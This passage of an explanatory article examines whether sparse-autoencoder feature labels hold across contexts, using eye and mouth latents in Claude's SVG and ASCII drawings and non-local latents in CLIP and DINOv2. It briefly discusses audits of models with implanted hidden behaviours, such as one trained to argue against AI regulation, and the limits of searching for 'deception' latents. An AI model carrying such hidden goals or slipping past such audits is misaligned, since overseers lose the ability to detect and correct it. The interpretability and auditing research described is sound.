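# How features for parts depend on the whole in neural networks, and what this means for interpretability audits

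## Features, their labels and the assumption that audits make

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network computes by studying the numbers inside it. A feature is a direction in those numbers that stands for some property of the input, such as the presence of a dog or an error in a line of code. Some features stand for parts, such as an eye or a wheel, which seldom appear on their own. A feature for eyes might respond to any eye or only to an eye in a face, and the difference matters in practice. People who audit a model for hidden or unwanted behaviour often choose features by their short descriptions, and they usually assume that each description holds in every setting.

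### What the vector at one position contains

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vision transformer, the corresponding network for images, cuts a picture into a grid of square patches and treats each patch as a token. Both networks assign each token a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and revise these vectors layer by layer. The vectors are called the network's activations. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of the vision model DINOv2 that produces 261 vectors per image, each 768 numbers long.

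Information moves between positions through attention. Each layer has several attention heads, and a head computes for position i a weighted average over positions j:

oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ V hⱼ, with αᵢⱼ ≥ 0 and Σⱼ αᵢⱼ = 1

Here hⱼ is the vector at position j, V is a learned matrix, and the weights αᵢⱼ depend on how well positions i and j match. The layer adds the output of its heads to the vector at position i. After a few layers, the vector at a patch that shows an eye can also contain a lot of information about the nose, hairline and background.

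Which surroundings can affect a vector depends on the network. In a causal language model, the kind used in chatbots, αᵢⱼ is zero whenever j comes later than i. In "the eye of the horse", the vector at "eye" therefore cannot depend on "horse", though the vector at "horse" can depend on "eye". In a vision transformer, the vector at each patch can depend on every other patch.

### Directions, dictionaries and labels

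Most tools for reading these vectors rest on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, define it for a single activation vector h as

h ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ dᵢ

under three conditions: there are far more directions dᵢ than h has numbers, the directions lie nearly at right angles to one another, and only a few of the coefficients zᵢ differ from zero for any given h.

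The linear representation hypothesis is false as a claim about all features. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples, including the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. The hypothesis is very hard to refute if it covers only some features, because any failure can be treated as an exception. They recommend stating each claim for one model, one layer, one feature and one set of test inputs. The test inputs matter because they determine the context in which a feature appears. For example, a direction that tracks eyes across a set of portraits may do badly on a set of images showing only eyes.

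A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such directions. Its encoder computes how strongly each entry of a large dictionary applies to an activation vector x, and its decoder rebuilds x from those entries. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied this form to Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet:

Encoder: fᵢ(x) = ReLU(wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

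Decoder: x̂ = b₀ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Loss, averaged over many x: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises heavy use of the dictionary, and λ sets the balance between them. Each dictionary entry is a latent, and a latent fires on x when fᵢ(x) is above zero. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 fired on a token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Many papers call the latents themselves features, but distinguishing the two terms is safer because a latent is only the SAE's candidate for a feature of the network.

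A label is a short description of what a latent responds to, usually written by a language model. Steering means adding a feature's direction to the activations during a run, or subtracting it, to change the output.

An SAE encodes each vector separately. Mencattini and colleagues prove that shuffling an image's patch vectors shuffles the codes in the same way and leaves the loss unchanged. So if a latent's response to an eye changes with the surroundings, the change must come from the vector at the eye, which attention has already mixed with information from other patches. How much any one latent reflects that change depends on the SAE's directions and thresholds.

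### Parts and kinds

The literature uses "hierarchy" both for kinds (a poodle is a dog) and for parts (an eye is part of a face), but the two relations have different implications for a dictionary. A latent for dogs should fire on every poodle, because every poodle is a dog. But an eye is not a face, and a picture can show either without the other. *A Variability-Based Framework for Interpretable Naming in Formal and Relational Concept Analysis* (2026), which deals with naming concepts in data models, notes that a car and a wheel need not share any description, and recommends the name "car wheel" where "wheel" is ambiguous. The label of a part latent may also need to name the whole.

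Part-of relations are also less consistently transitive than kind-of relations. *The quasi-semantic competence of LLMs* (Proietti and Lenci, 2025) gives the example of a feather, which is part of a wing and so part of a bird. But although a branch is part of a tree and a tree is part of a forest, the branch is not part of the forest in the same sense.

Much of the work on hierarchy in SAEs is about categories and their subcategories. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) builds on the finding that the vector for "corgi" is the vector for "dog" plus a second vector that narrows it down. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) counts part-whole relations as another ordering from general to specific, and requires an active child latent to come with an active parent. That requirement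 follows from the meaning of the words for poodles and dogs, but it is an empirical question for eyes and faces. An eye latent that fires only when a face latent does may depend on the face, or the test images may contain very few eyes outside faces.

Language models seem to encode the two relations differently as well, at least for single words. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists the kind relation as linear in Llama 3 8B and the part-whole relation as not observed in Llama 2 7B. The earlier test of part-whole relations used only 13 word pairs, so Proietti and Lenci ran the same method on 1,742. They averaged the difference between part vector and whole vector over all pairs but one, then checked whether the remaining pair pointed the same way. Between 27% and 31% of pairs pointed the wrong way, depending on which table of word vectors they used. Separate directions for vehicles, mammals,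 buildings and birds did much better. Pairs had average dot products of 32 to 44 with the direction for their own class, and of −2 to 9 with the others. Llama 2 appears to have something like "part of a bird" and "part of a vehicle" without a general "part of". These are fixed word vectors, computed without context, so the result leaves open how parts are represented after attention.

### Three claims inside one assumption

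Context invariance is the assumption that a latent fires on its labelled concept, and has the same effect, wherever the concept appears. It contains three claims, and any of them can fail while the other two hold:

- The latent fires wherever the concept is present. Researchers call this sensitivity.
- The latent fires only where the concept is present. This is specificity.
- The latent's effect on the output is the same in every context.

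Templeton and colleagues had good evidence for specificity in a few hand-picked cases. A language model rated about a thousand activations of each latent against its description. Nearly all the strong activations fitted the description, while weak ones tended to be for related things. They found sensitivity hard to measure because it requires an unbiased supply of new text about the concept, so they made only a basic check and left the rest to later work.

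In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) showed a language model 15 passages on which a latent fired, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how often the latent fired on the new passages. Among 1,347 latents with high interpretability scores, 82 (6%) fired on half of the new passages or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Human raters found 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the real ones, against 83% for genuine examples, so bad imitations do not explain the misses. The 6% figure probably understates how common context dependence is, because Tian and colleagues had already excluded every latent that often stopped firing when they cut its own examples down to ten tokens on either side. That step would have removed latents that need more preceding text.

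Specificity can fail in ways that are not apparent from a label. Fel and colleagues describe latents in DINOv2 that fire everywhere in an image except on the object they help to classify.

The usual evidence for the claim about effects comes from steering. When Templeton and colleagues held the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at ten times its maximum, the model began to describe itself as the bridge. This result in one prompt does not show that the latent has the same effect across prompts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists "universality", meaning that the same direction applies across contexts and even languages, among the properties that linear methods assume, and adds that directions drift in practice. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) report that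 steering along one direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation. They also fitted a direction that separated true from false answers in an empty context. After a few turns in which the user declared it "opposite day", false answers lay further along the "true" direction than true ones did. They obtained these directions with a classifier, not an SAE, but they argue that SAEs also depend on directions keeping the same meaning.

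There is a theoretical case on the other side. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that transformers pass information along through linear maps, and that any feature which such a map can read out must occupy the same subspace in every context. Where that subspace is a single direction, the vector in context c splits into

h(c) = α(c) d + η(c)

where d is the feature's fixed direction and η(c) is everything at right angles to it. This is a real form of invariance, and weaker than the one an auditor needs. The size α(c) still varies with context, and detection works by checking whether the projection onto d exceeds some threshold. An eye feature whose α is large inside faces and close to zero elsewhere has a perfectly stable direction and misses every loose eye. The theorem also starts from features that one fixed linear readout recovers in all contexts,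 which leaves it open how many features are like that.

### Taking the whole away from the part

Ordinary data cannot settle whether a part latent needs the whole, because eyes and faces nearly always come together. An experimenter has to separate them, which takes four inputs:

| | Whole present | Whole absent |
|---|---|---|
| Part present | An eye in a face | An eye alone |
| Part absent | A face with the eyes removed | Neither |

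Measurements must all be taken at the same patch or token, where the part is or would have been. In a causal language model, the whole must also come before the part in the text, because otherwise it can't affect the vector at the part. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes an eye feature that behaves this way in drawings written as code.

Sensitivity predicts a high activation in both cells of the upper row, and specificity predicts roughly zero in both cells of the lower one. A single number, the interaction, captures how far the response to the part depends on the whole being there:

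interaction = a(part, whole) − a(part alone) − a(whole alone) + a(neither)

The two subtractions remove what the part and the whole each contribute on their own. They also subtract the baseline twice, so the last term adds it back once. Some invented activations illustrate the formula.

| Latent | Part in whole | Part alone | Whole alone | Neither | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional eye detector | 8 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
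| Conditional eye detector | 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Eye-plus-face detector | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

On ordinary portraits, all three latents have an activation of 8 at the eye, so all three would probably get the label "eye". The interaction distinguishes the conditional detector, for which it is 8 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 7. The eye-plus-face detector has an interaction of zero, even though its response to an eye falls from 8 to 5 when the face is removed, because the face contributes 3 with or without the eye. This detector fails on specificity, but the interaction alone doesn't show that, so an experimenter should also report all four activations.

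The ReLU in the SAE's encoder can create an interaction that isn't in the network. Suppose wᵢ · x + bᵢ equals −6, plus 5 if there is an eye and plus 4 if there is a face. The four inputs, in the order of the table, then give 3, −1, −2 and −6, and the interaction is 3 + 1 + 2 − 6 = 0. After the ReLU the activations are 3, 0, 0 and 0, and the interaction is 3. The network in this example only added up evidence for an eye and evidence for a face, but the SAE's threshold made the latent fire only when both are present. Computing the interaction before and after the ReLU distinguishes an interaction in the network from one created by the threshold.

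To test the claim about effects, the experimenter has to intervene. They can use the same design, adding the same amount of the latent's direction with the whole present and with it absent, then comparing how far the output moves.

### What a search by label takes for granted

An auditor cannot inspect millions of latents one by one, so the labels are used to choose which ones to inspect. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, tested an automated investigator on language models with implanted hidden behaviours. One of the investigator's tools listed the SAE latents that fired most on 50 generic prompts. For a model that had learned to argue against AI regulation, the list contained clusters with labels such as "regulatory frameworks". The investigator followed up on these labels and confirmed the behaviour. Without the tool, it never found this behaviour in that group of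 models. Over the whole benchmark, however, SAEs gave only limited help.

Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, go further in reusing labels. They interpret one dictionary for a panel of models and then attach each new model to it, on the grounds that a new model does not change what activates a feature or what the feature means. However, they treat the labels as hypotheses to be checked against held-out examples, altered prompts and interventions.

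Each use of the index depends on a different claim. An auditor who sees a latent labelled "deception" fire and concludes that deception is present relies on specificity. An auditor who steers with that latent in a test prompt and expects the same result in deployment relies on a constant effect. Probably the most common use is to look up "deception", find that the latent stayed at zero throughout a transcript, and conclude that deception is absent. That inference requires sensitivity, and a latent like the conditional eye detector may stay at zero even when the part is present, because the surroundings are wrong.

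## Eye and mouth features in drawings written as text

*Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025) describes a latent in a commercial language model that fires on the eyes in a drawing made of text, but only if enough of the face comes before them. The drawings were in two formats, ASCII art and SVG. ASCII art builds a picture from keyboard characters on successive lines, and might use an @ for an eye. SVG is a code for images in which each element defines a shape by its position, size and colour.

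The three researchers studied two Anthropic models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, before its training as an assistant. The latents came from SAEs on a middle layer. Claude wrote the first smiley faces, and the researchers deleted all comments and descriptions so that no word in the text identified the picture or its parts. One latent in Haiku fired on the eyes of both the ASCII face and the SVG face, and on prose about eyes in several languages. Haiku therefore has at least one direction that represents eyes in both prose and drawings.

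Anthropic asks readers to treat these results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting. Tarng and colleagues picked a few drawings by hand and report no counts or error rates. Their examples are good evidence that such latents exist, but show little about how common they are or how reliably they behave as shown.

### The face has to come first

An @ on its own did not activate the eye latent. The latent did activate when the drawing had just a single underscore for the top of the head and slashes for the forehead, followed by two @s. In the SVG version, one circle for the face was enough.

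Tokenisation may explain part of the ASCII result. Tokenisers often merge neighbouring characters, so an @ among spaces and slashes can reach the network as a different token from an @ alone. *Perceptual Gaps* (2026), which tests ASCII art as a CAPTCHA, suggests this as one reason language models do badly on such pictures. This is less of a problem with SVG, because an experimenter can move a whole line of code without changing its characters.

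Tarng and colleagues then moved the eyes above the face, with as complete a face as possible below them, including a yellow fill. The activation disappeared, which they take as a demonstration of how important the framing context is. But these are causal models, so for the eye latent a complete face that comes later is the same as no face. A minimal drawing shows the difference. Here the outline comes first:

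```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <circle cx="50" cy="50" r="40" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
  <circle cx="36" cy="42" r="4"/>
  <circle cx="64" cy="42" r="4"/>
</svg>
```

And here the eyes come first:

```
<svg viewBox="0 0 100 100">
  <circle cx="36" cy="42" r="4"/>
  <circle cx="64" cy="42" r="4"/>
  <circle cx="50" cy="50" r="40" fill="none" stroke="black"/>
</svg>
```

Both versions produce the same picture, but only in the first can the vectors on the two eye lines contain information about the large circle. In the second, a latent that depends on an outline therefore stays at zero on both eye lines, even though anyone looking at the picture would see two eyes.

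The outline has no fill because SVG paints shapes in the order of the code, and a filled face would cover any eyes that came before it. If the yellow face in the original test was opaque, the finished picture had no visible eyes, and it was arguably correct for the eye latent to be inactive. In ASCII art, moving the @s up a few lines puts them above the head, where they are no longer part of a face. An unfilled SVG outline avoids both problems because the code can be reordered without changing the picture.

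### A dog with its lines rearranged

For Sonnet 4.5, Tarng and colleagues used a more complex SVG drawing of a dog. They found latents for many body parts, and the ones for eyes, mouth and nose also fired on the ASCII face. Several latents often fired on the same piece of code, but each fired most strongly on the shape that drew its body part.

When the researchers rearranged the four lines that defined the dog's eyes and pupils, only the eye that ended up at the top of the file stopped activating the latent. The first shape after that eye was an ellipse for the torso, and eye-like shapes anywhere after the ellipse could activate the latent. So the latent doesn't always depend on a face. The relevant whole may be any animal, or the model may treat the ellipse as a possible head, since nothing earlier in the code rules that out.

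The dog drawing also produced false detections. The eye latent fired on the ears and the nose. A latent for mouths and lips fired most on the left jowl, which is part of the mouth. It also fired weakly at the start of the tail's curve but stopped as soon as the coordinates began. When Tarng and colleagues moved the mouth and tail curves away from the eyes, the mouth latent fired most on the dog's collar, a red rounded rectangle, and stayed active into the definition of the bell. They did not determine whether this was due to the collar's shape or its closeness to the eyes.

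A dog drawn by a person gave a similar result for noses. Its code defined the nose before the eyes, and no nose latent fired. When the researchers moved the same circle after the eyes in the code, nose latents fired on it. In a drawing of a pelican on a bicycle, they also found latents for wheels, feet, eyes and a mouth on the corresponding code, plus one for soft textures on the wings.

The reports on colour and size seem to conflict. In the smiley, the eye latent was sensitive to the colour of the circles, the width and height of the whole image, and the number of characters in each ASCII line. In the dog, the latents were "quite resilient" to changes of colour or radius, and Tarng and colleagues add that the same was true in Haiku, the model they used for the smiley. A threshold could explain the difference. Suppose the right colour adds 1 to the evidence for an eye. If the total evidence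 in a sparse smiley is only 0.5 above the latent's threshold, changing the colour switches the latent off. If the total in a detailed dog is 5 above the threshold, the same change only lowers the activation from 5 to 4. This is a guess, and checking it would require activation values for both drawings.

### What the drawings tested

These manipulations cover only part of the design that crosses the presence of the part with the presence of the whole.

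| Condition | Drawing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Part and whole | Eye after a face outline or a torso | Eye latent fires |
| Part alone | @ on its own; eyes above the face; dog's eye above the torso | Eye latent silent or weaker |
| Whole alone | No drawing with the eyes removed, but ears, nose and collar are partial substitutes | Eye latent fires on ears and nose, mouth latent on collar |
| Neither | No result reported | – |

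The first two rows show a strong dependence on context. The third row is also needed, because an eye latent that fires on a dog's ear is partly responding to the dog. With invented activations of 8 on the eye, 0 on the lone circle and 3 on the ear, the interaction between part and whole is 8 − 0 − 3 + 0 = 5. Using only the first two conditions would give 8.

Whether the second condition contains the part is also debatable. A black circle depicts an eye only when it is part of a face, unlike a photograph of an eye. The latent's response to prose supports this distinction, because there the word "eye" was enough to activate it without a drawn face. The latent probably responds to whatever the model has so far identified as an eye, and the model needs more context to identify a circle that way than a word. If so, the latent isn't faulty when it doesn't activate on a lone circle, but it still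 misses an eye in the finished drawing if the code defines that eye before providing enough context.

### Recognising a face or predicting the next shape

Tarng and colleagues compare the false detections to pareidolia, the human tendency to see faces in objects such as clouds. In their account, the model represents the whole drawing and interprets each new shape as one of its parts. A more modest explanation is that the model has learned the order in which shapes usually appear in such files. If the outline tends to come first, then the eyes, then the nose and mouth, a small circle after a large one is probably an eye, wherever it sits in the picture.

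The early eye that did not register does not help us choose between these explanations. At that point a causal model has processed neither the rest of the face nor any earlier shapes, so it cannot recognise the face or use the usual order of shapes. The nose that registered only after the eyes also fits both explanations. The collar fits the second slightly better, because it registered as a mouth when the real mouth was moved away from the eyes.

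The mouth latent fired a little when the tail's curve began and stopped once the coordinates appeared. This is evidence that the model was using the shape's geometry and not order alone. But it could do that by checking one shape at a time, without combining the shapes into a picture.

A better test would keep the shapes in the same order but change their layout. In the smiley above, changing one eye's coordinates to cx="5" and cy="95" moves it to a corner outside the face, about 64 units from the centre of a circle with a radius of 40. The eye is still the second or third shape in the file, so a latent that depends on the order of shapes should still fire, while one that depends on the assembled picture should not. Tarng and colleagues report no test like this.

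Behavioural tests leave the same gap. *Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?* (2024) asked language models questions about SVG drawings, showing them only the code, then asked again after shifting or rotating the drawings. Most models answered consistently. InternLM2.5-7B scored 0.81 for consistency after a shift and 0.78 after a shift with rotation. Models therefore probably don't rely on memorised coordinates. However, consistent answers can still be wrong. Gemma 1.1 2B scored 0.95 for consistency after a shift, but its average accuracy was only 0.32. Shifting and rotating also preserve the order of the code and the relative positions of the shapes, so the result fits both explanations.

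Newer evidence suggests that a network can learn to picture what code would draw. *Uncovering Understanding-Generation Synergy in Native Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) used 359,000 pairs of SVG code and images to train models to turn code into pictures and pictures into code. Given only a drawing's code, models trained on both tasks were better at answering questions about its appearance. The paper's interpretation is that these models internally simulate what the code would draw. Claude writes SVG as text and doesn't need to produce the pixels, so the finding makes such a simulation more plausible in Sonnet 4.5 but doesn't show that it has one.

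It is also unknown how the latents come to activate. Tarng and colleagues did not investigate this computation, and they list it as an open question. They say that a circle activates eye features only inside a structure that activates face features, but this correlation could arise if the same earlier text activates both. Suppressing the face features and measuring the eye latent again would show whether the eye latent depends on them.

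### Turning a smile into a frown

The steering results are the best evidence that these features affect what the model draws. Tarng and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 the code for a yellow smiley, again without labels, and asked for a simple drawing in a similar style. Without steering, the model copied the face but placed the smile slightly lower. When they subtracted a "say smile" feature, the model drew a frown, and when they subtracted it at about half that strength, the model drew a straight mouth. Subtracting the same feature also turned the smile in the ASCII face into a frown.

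In the smiley's code, the mouth is a single curve. Its ends are at y = 60, and its control point, which pulls the middle of the curve towards it, is at y = 80. In SVG, y increases downwards, so the middle of the curve is lower than its ends and the mouth smiles. To draw a frown with the same kind of curve, the model has to put the control point above the ends. A feature that the researchers found with ordinary sentences about smiling can therefore change the geometry of a drawing.

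Adding a "say cat" feature produced ears, whiskers and a muzzle, and a "say wrinkles" feature produced wrinkles. Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Visual Features Across Modalities*, describes more of the pictures, including a pink unicorn with a yellow horn. Steering towards "eye" turned the whole face into one eye, a white circle with a large black pupil, so adding the direction for a part does not necessarily add that part to the existing whole.

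These are selected successes from one request, with no success rate or comparison to random directions. They are also very weak evidence about whether the features have a constant effect, because the starting drawing was always a face. Testing that would require applying "say smile" with the same strength to a drawing of something else, for example a house.

Some features steered the model much better than others. Tarng and colleagues found that motor features, which make the model more likely to output particular words, were more effective for steering than perceptual features, which fire on text about a concept. The motor feature "say smile" fired just before the smile in the ASCII face.

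The encoder vector determines when a latent fires, whereas steering adds the decoder vector. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as a detector and the decoder as a generator. SAE training does not guarantee that the direction that best detects smiles also best produces them.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the difference between input and output features in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google. For each latent, they listed the 20 tokens that its decoder vector promotes most. The input score is the share of the latent's top activating tokens that are on this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the latent promotes the listed tokens after the neutral words "In my experience,". Of 100 random latents from each layer, few had high values of both scores. High input scores occurred in early layers and high output scores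 in late layers.

One latent with an input score of 0.82 fired on the word "primary". Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". A latent for "hair" had an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced fluent sentences about hair. Removing latents with low output scores raised the average number of favoured tokens per generated text from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. These results support the observation about motor features with far more data, though only for prose. The match is also imperfect because Tarng and colleagues found their features in middle layers, which scored low on both measures in Gemma.

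*Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) found that models were 13 to 27 percentage points better at interpreting ASCII layouts than at drawing them. So if an auditor finds a latent that reliably detects something in a drawing, that is only weak evidence that the latent also controls what the model draws.

### Follow-ups in 2026

No one seems to have directly replicated the drawing study. RSS Parrot's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, a feed of posts by Anthropic's interpretability team, lists nine later posts, up to early July 2026, and none of their descriptions mentions a replication. Two of these posts are relevant to the study's findings.

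The first continues the work on steering. In *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) asked a model for the colour of grass and found two features that fired on the same token, had similar top examples and promoted words for green. Suppressing one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature connected to later features for colour codes. When they asked for the hex code of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, which is blue. So the effect of a "green" feature depended on the question, which was not apparent from its top examples.

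Goel and colleagues then tested whether a language model could pick the effective feature from each of ten groups of three to five lookalikes. They scored each ranking from 0 (right feature first) to 1 (right feature last), so random guessing would average 0.5. With top activating examples alone, the model scored 0.457. Adding the words that each feature promotes improved the score only to 0.446, while adding its downstream connections instead improved it to 0.381. With all three, the model scored 0.355. Ten groups is a small sample, but the model was barely better than chance at predicting what a feature does from examples of what makes it fire.

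The second post supports the claim that Claude identifies the parts of a typed face, and it does so without an SAE. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces the Jacobian lens, which translates an activation vector into a ranked list of words. For each layer, the researchers measure how a small change in the vector h at one position changes the final vectors there and at later positions. They average this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J, and then compute

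lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J h))

where norm rescales the vector, W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn final vectors into scores for words, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The top words are the ones that h would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later.

Heaven (2026), in *Anthropic found a hidden space where Claude puzzles over concepts*, reports that when the lens was applied to an ASCII face, it returned "eye" for the "o", "nose" and "face" for the "^", and "smile" for the dash. This makes it less likely that the part features come from SAE training. But the face was complete and in its normal order, so the example doesn't show whether the same words would appear if the parts were scrambled or shown alone. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* predicts that the lens will miss some concepts and report others falsely. It also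 notes that the lens finds the variables a model stores but doesn't show how the model computes them.

Outsiders can now run the missing tests with *jacobian-lens*, the code that Anthropic released with the paper. It works on open models such as Qwen and includes the ASCII face as an example. An SVG smiley with one eye in the corner would be an easy next experiment.

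## Image features that fire away from what causes them

The eye latent in the SVG drawings depended on earlier code. In a vision transformer, a latent can depend on any part of the picture, and it sometimes fires on a patch that looks unrelated to its label. Researchers usually interpret image latents with an activation map, which shows the patches where the latent fires but not the patches that made it fire.

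### How a latent can fire on an empty floor

Suppose a latent for spilled pills fires when the evidence for pills in a patch's vector exceeds 4. A patch of bare floor starts with none. In an earlier layer, an attention head copies a vector with pill evidence of 10 from a patch that shows pills, using a weight of 0.6. This adds 0.6 × 10 = 6 to the floor patch's evidence, so the latent fires on the floor with an activation of 6 − 4 = 2. The latent may not fire on the pills at all, because the head's matrix V can write information in a different direction from the one it came from.

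Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, therefore trace each activation back to the input. They call the result the latent's effective receptive field (ERF):

ERFₖ(I) = {(p, A(p | zₖ, I)) : p ∈ I}

Here I is an image, p is one of its patches, zₖ is the activation of latent k, and A is the amount of that activation that an attribution method assigns to p. An ERF is a second map of the same image, with a score for each patch's contribution. The term originally meant the region that typically influences a unit. In their follow-up, *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, Kim, Han and Kwak (2026) call their version "instance-specific" because it applies to one latent in one image.

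Han and colleagues compared four ways to calculate A:

- Gradients measure how much the activation changes when a patch changes very slightly.
- Integrated Gradients adds up the gradients along a path from a baseline, such as a blank image, to the real image.
- KernelSHAP hides many different combinations of patches and fits a weighted linear model to the resulting activations.
- AttnLRP starts with the activation and passes it back through the network layer by layer, dividing it among the inputs to each layer according to their contributions. It has special rules for attention.

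### The insertion test

Han and colleagues studied CLIP ViT-L/14, an image model trained to match pictures with captions. They trained one Matryoshka SAE per layer on 500 million patches from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first part of the dictionary is also trained to reconstruct the activations on its own.

To check whether the ERFs had found the right patches, they used an insertion test:

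1. Rank the patches of an image by their attribution scores for one latent.
2. Start with a blank image.
3. Insert the original patches in order of rank, and record the latent's activation as the image fills up.
4. Calculate the area under the curve of activation against patches inserted. A larger area means that the activation recovered sooner.
5. Repeat the test with the patches ranked by the latent's activation on them, and compare the areas over many images and latents.

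For example, suppose a latent has an activation of 10 on the full image. If inserting four patches in order of attribution produces activations of 6, 9, 10 and 10, the average is 8.75. If inserting them in the order given by the activation map produces 1, 2, 7 and 10, the average is 5, so the attribution scores were better at identifying the patches that activate the latent.

Attribution did better than the activation map across the layers. AttnLRP did best, with Integrated Gradients close behind. Attribution was slightly better even for latents that fire where one would expect.

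The insertion test shows that the chosen patches are enough to restore much of the activation, but other patches might have been enough too, so the test doesn't show that the latent needs the chosen ones in the original picture. Kim and colleagues seem to accept this, since they call the test a proxy for sufficiency and renamed the method from "Causal Feature Explanation" to "Concept-Anchored Feature Explanation".

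### Roaring faces, despair and the number three

The latent most relevant to parts and wholes is one for a "roaring face". Han and colleagues report that it requires eyes and a nose together, so an open mouth alone would not activate it.

An attribution map can't establish the "together" part of this claim. Compare two invented latents, with attribution calculated as KernelSHAP does in the ideal case, by averaging what each part adds over every order of adding the parts:

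| Latent | Eyes and nose | Eyes only | Nose only | Neither | Attribution to eyes | Attribution to nose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Adds them up | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

For the first latent, whichever part is added second contributes all 8, so each part averages 4. For the second latent, each part always contributes 4. The two latents therefore have identical attribution scores, even though the interaction between eyes and nose is 8 for the first and 0 for the second. To tell the latents apart, an experimenter has to remove the eyes and leave the nose, then do the reverse. Han and colleagues don't report doing this for the roaring face.

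Han and colleagues' main example of a latent that fires away from its cause is the "despair" latent. In one image, it fires most on a patch of background floor, while its ERF highlights spilled pills some distance away. They add that the latent fires only when the pills appear with a frowning face. Someone who looked only at the most active patch would have no reason to suspect that the pills or the face mattered.

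Kim and colleagues label one latent in layer 22 "three". Its most active patches appear to have nothing in common, but its effective receptive field covers three round objects in one picture, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Apart from the digit, no single object in these pictures is an example of three, so it makes sense that the activation's location is uninformative.

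ERFs are also useful for the class token, an extra vector that summarises the image and doesn't belong to any patch. One class-token latent depends on green areas across the image, which no activation map over patches could show.

### How common non-local latents are

Han and colleagues checked the first 100 latents in each layer by hand and counted those whose most active patches didn't match their ERF. They found few before layer 9, all of them class-token latents. The share rose in later layers and peaked at about 14% in layer 22.

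This figure is a rough estimate. Even if the 100 latents were a random sample, a 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 22%. They were not, and the first latents in a Matryoshka SAE tend to be the most general, so the share in the rest of the dictionary could be higher or lower. Han and colleagues also acknowledge that deciding what counts as a mismatch is subjective, and call for an automated measure.

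Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, provide one, though it measures something different. They cut two overlapping crops from the same image, one patch apart both horizontally and vertically. The patches in the overlap contain identical pixels, but their positions differ between the crops, as does a thin strip at the edge of the picture. For each latent, they calculate how far the activation moves within the overlap, divide this distance by the overlap's diagonal, and average the result over the five images that activate the latent most.

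In the last layer of CLIP ViT-L/14, 4,881 of 32,768 latents (15%) scored above the threshold of 0.20. The similarity to 14% is probably a coincidence, because the layer, the SAE and the criterion all differed. With lower thresholds, the shares in two other CLIP models were 29% and 32%.

A high score means a latent's location is unstable, but a latent with a low score can still depend on context. For example, a latent that fires on eyes only inside faces would score low, because shifting the crop by one patch leaves nearly all faces intact.

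Most of the activation from high-scoring latents was on outlier tokens, which are patches with unusually long vectors. These tend to occur in plain areas of background and to contain information about the whole image. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) also reports that patches on nearly uniform regions can carry information about the image's class. The despair latent may fire on the floor because a patch with little content of its own has room for information about the rest of the picture.

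### "Elsewhere" latents in DINOv2

Fel and colleagues found a more regular pattern in DINOv2. They used an SAE with 32,000 latents, of which about eight fire on each token, and asked which latents matter most when a linear classifier uses DINOv2's vectors to name the object in a picture. Because the classifier is linear, a latent's contribution to a class is its average activation multiplied by the dot product of its direction and the classifier's weights for that class.

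For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the three most important latents fired across the background but not on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. To find out what made them fire, they used RISE, a method that covers random parts of the image and records the latent's activation each time:

score(i) = average activation over all masked images in which region i remains visible

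Each map took 8,000 runs of the model. The highest scores were on the animal, and removing the animal stopped the latents from firing. A latent of this kind fires on the grass because there is a rabbit in the picture.

An activation map would lead a reader to the wrong conclusion here. Invented activations show why:

| Latent | On the grass, rabbit present | On the grass, rabbit removed | On the rabbit |
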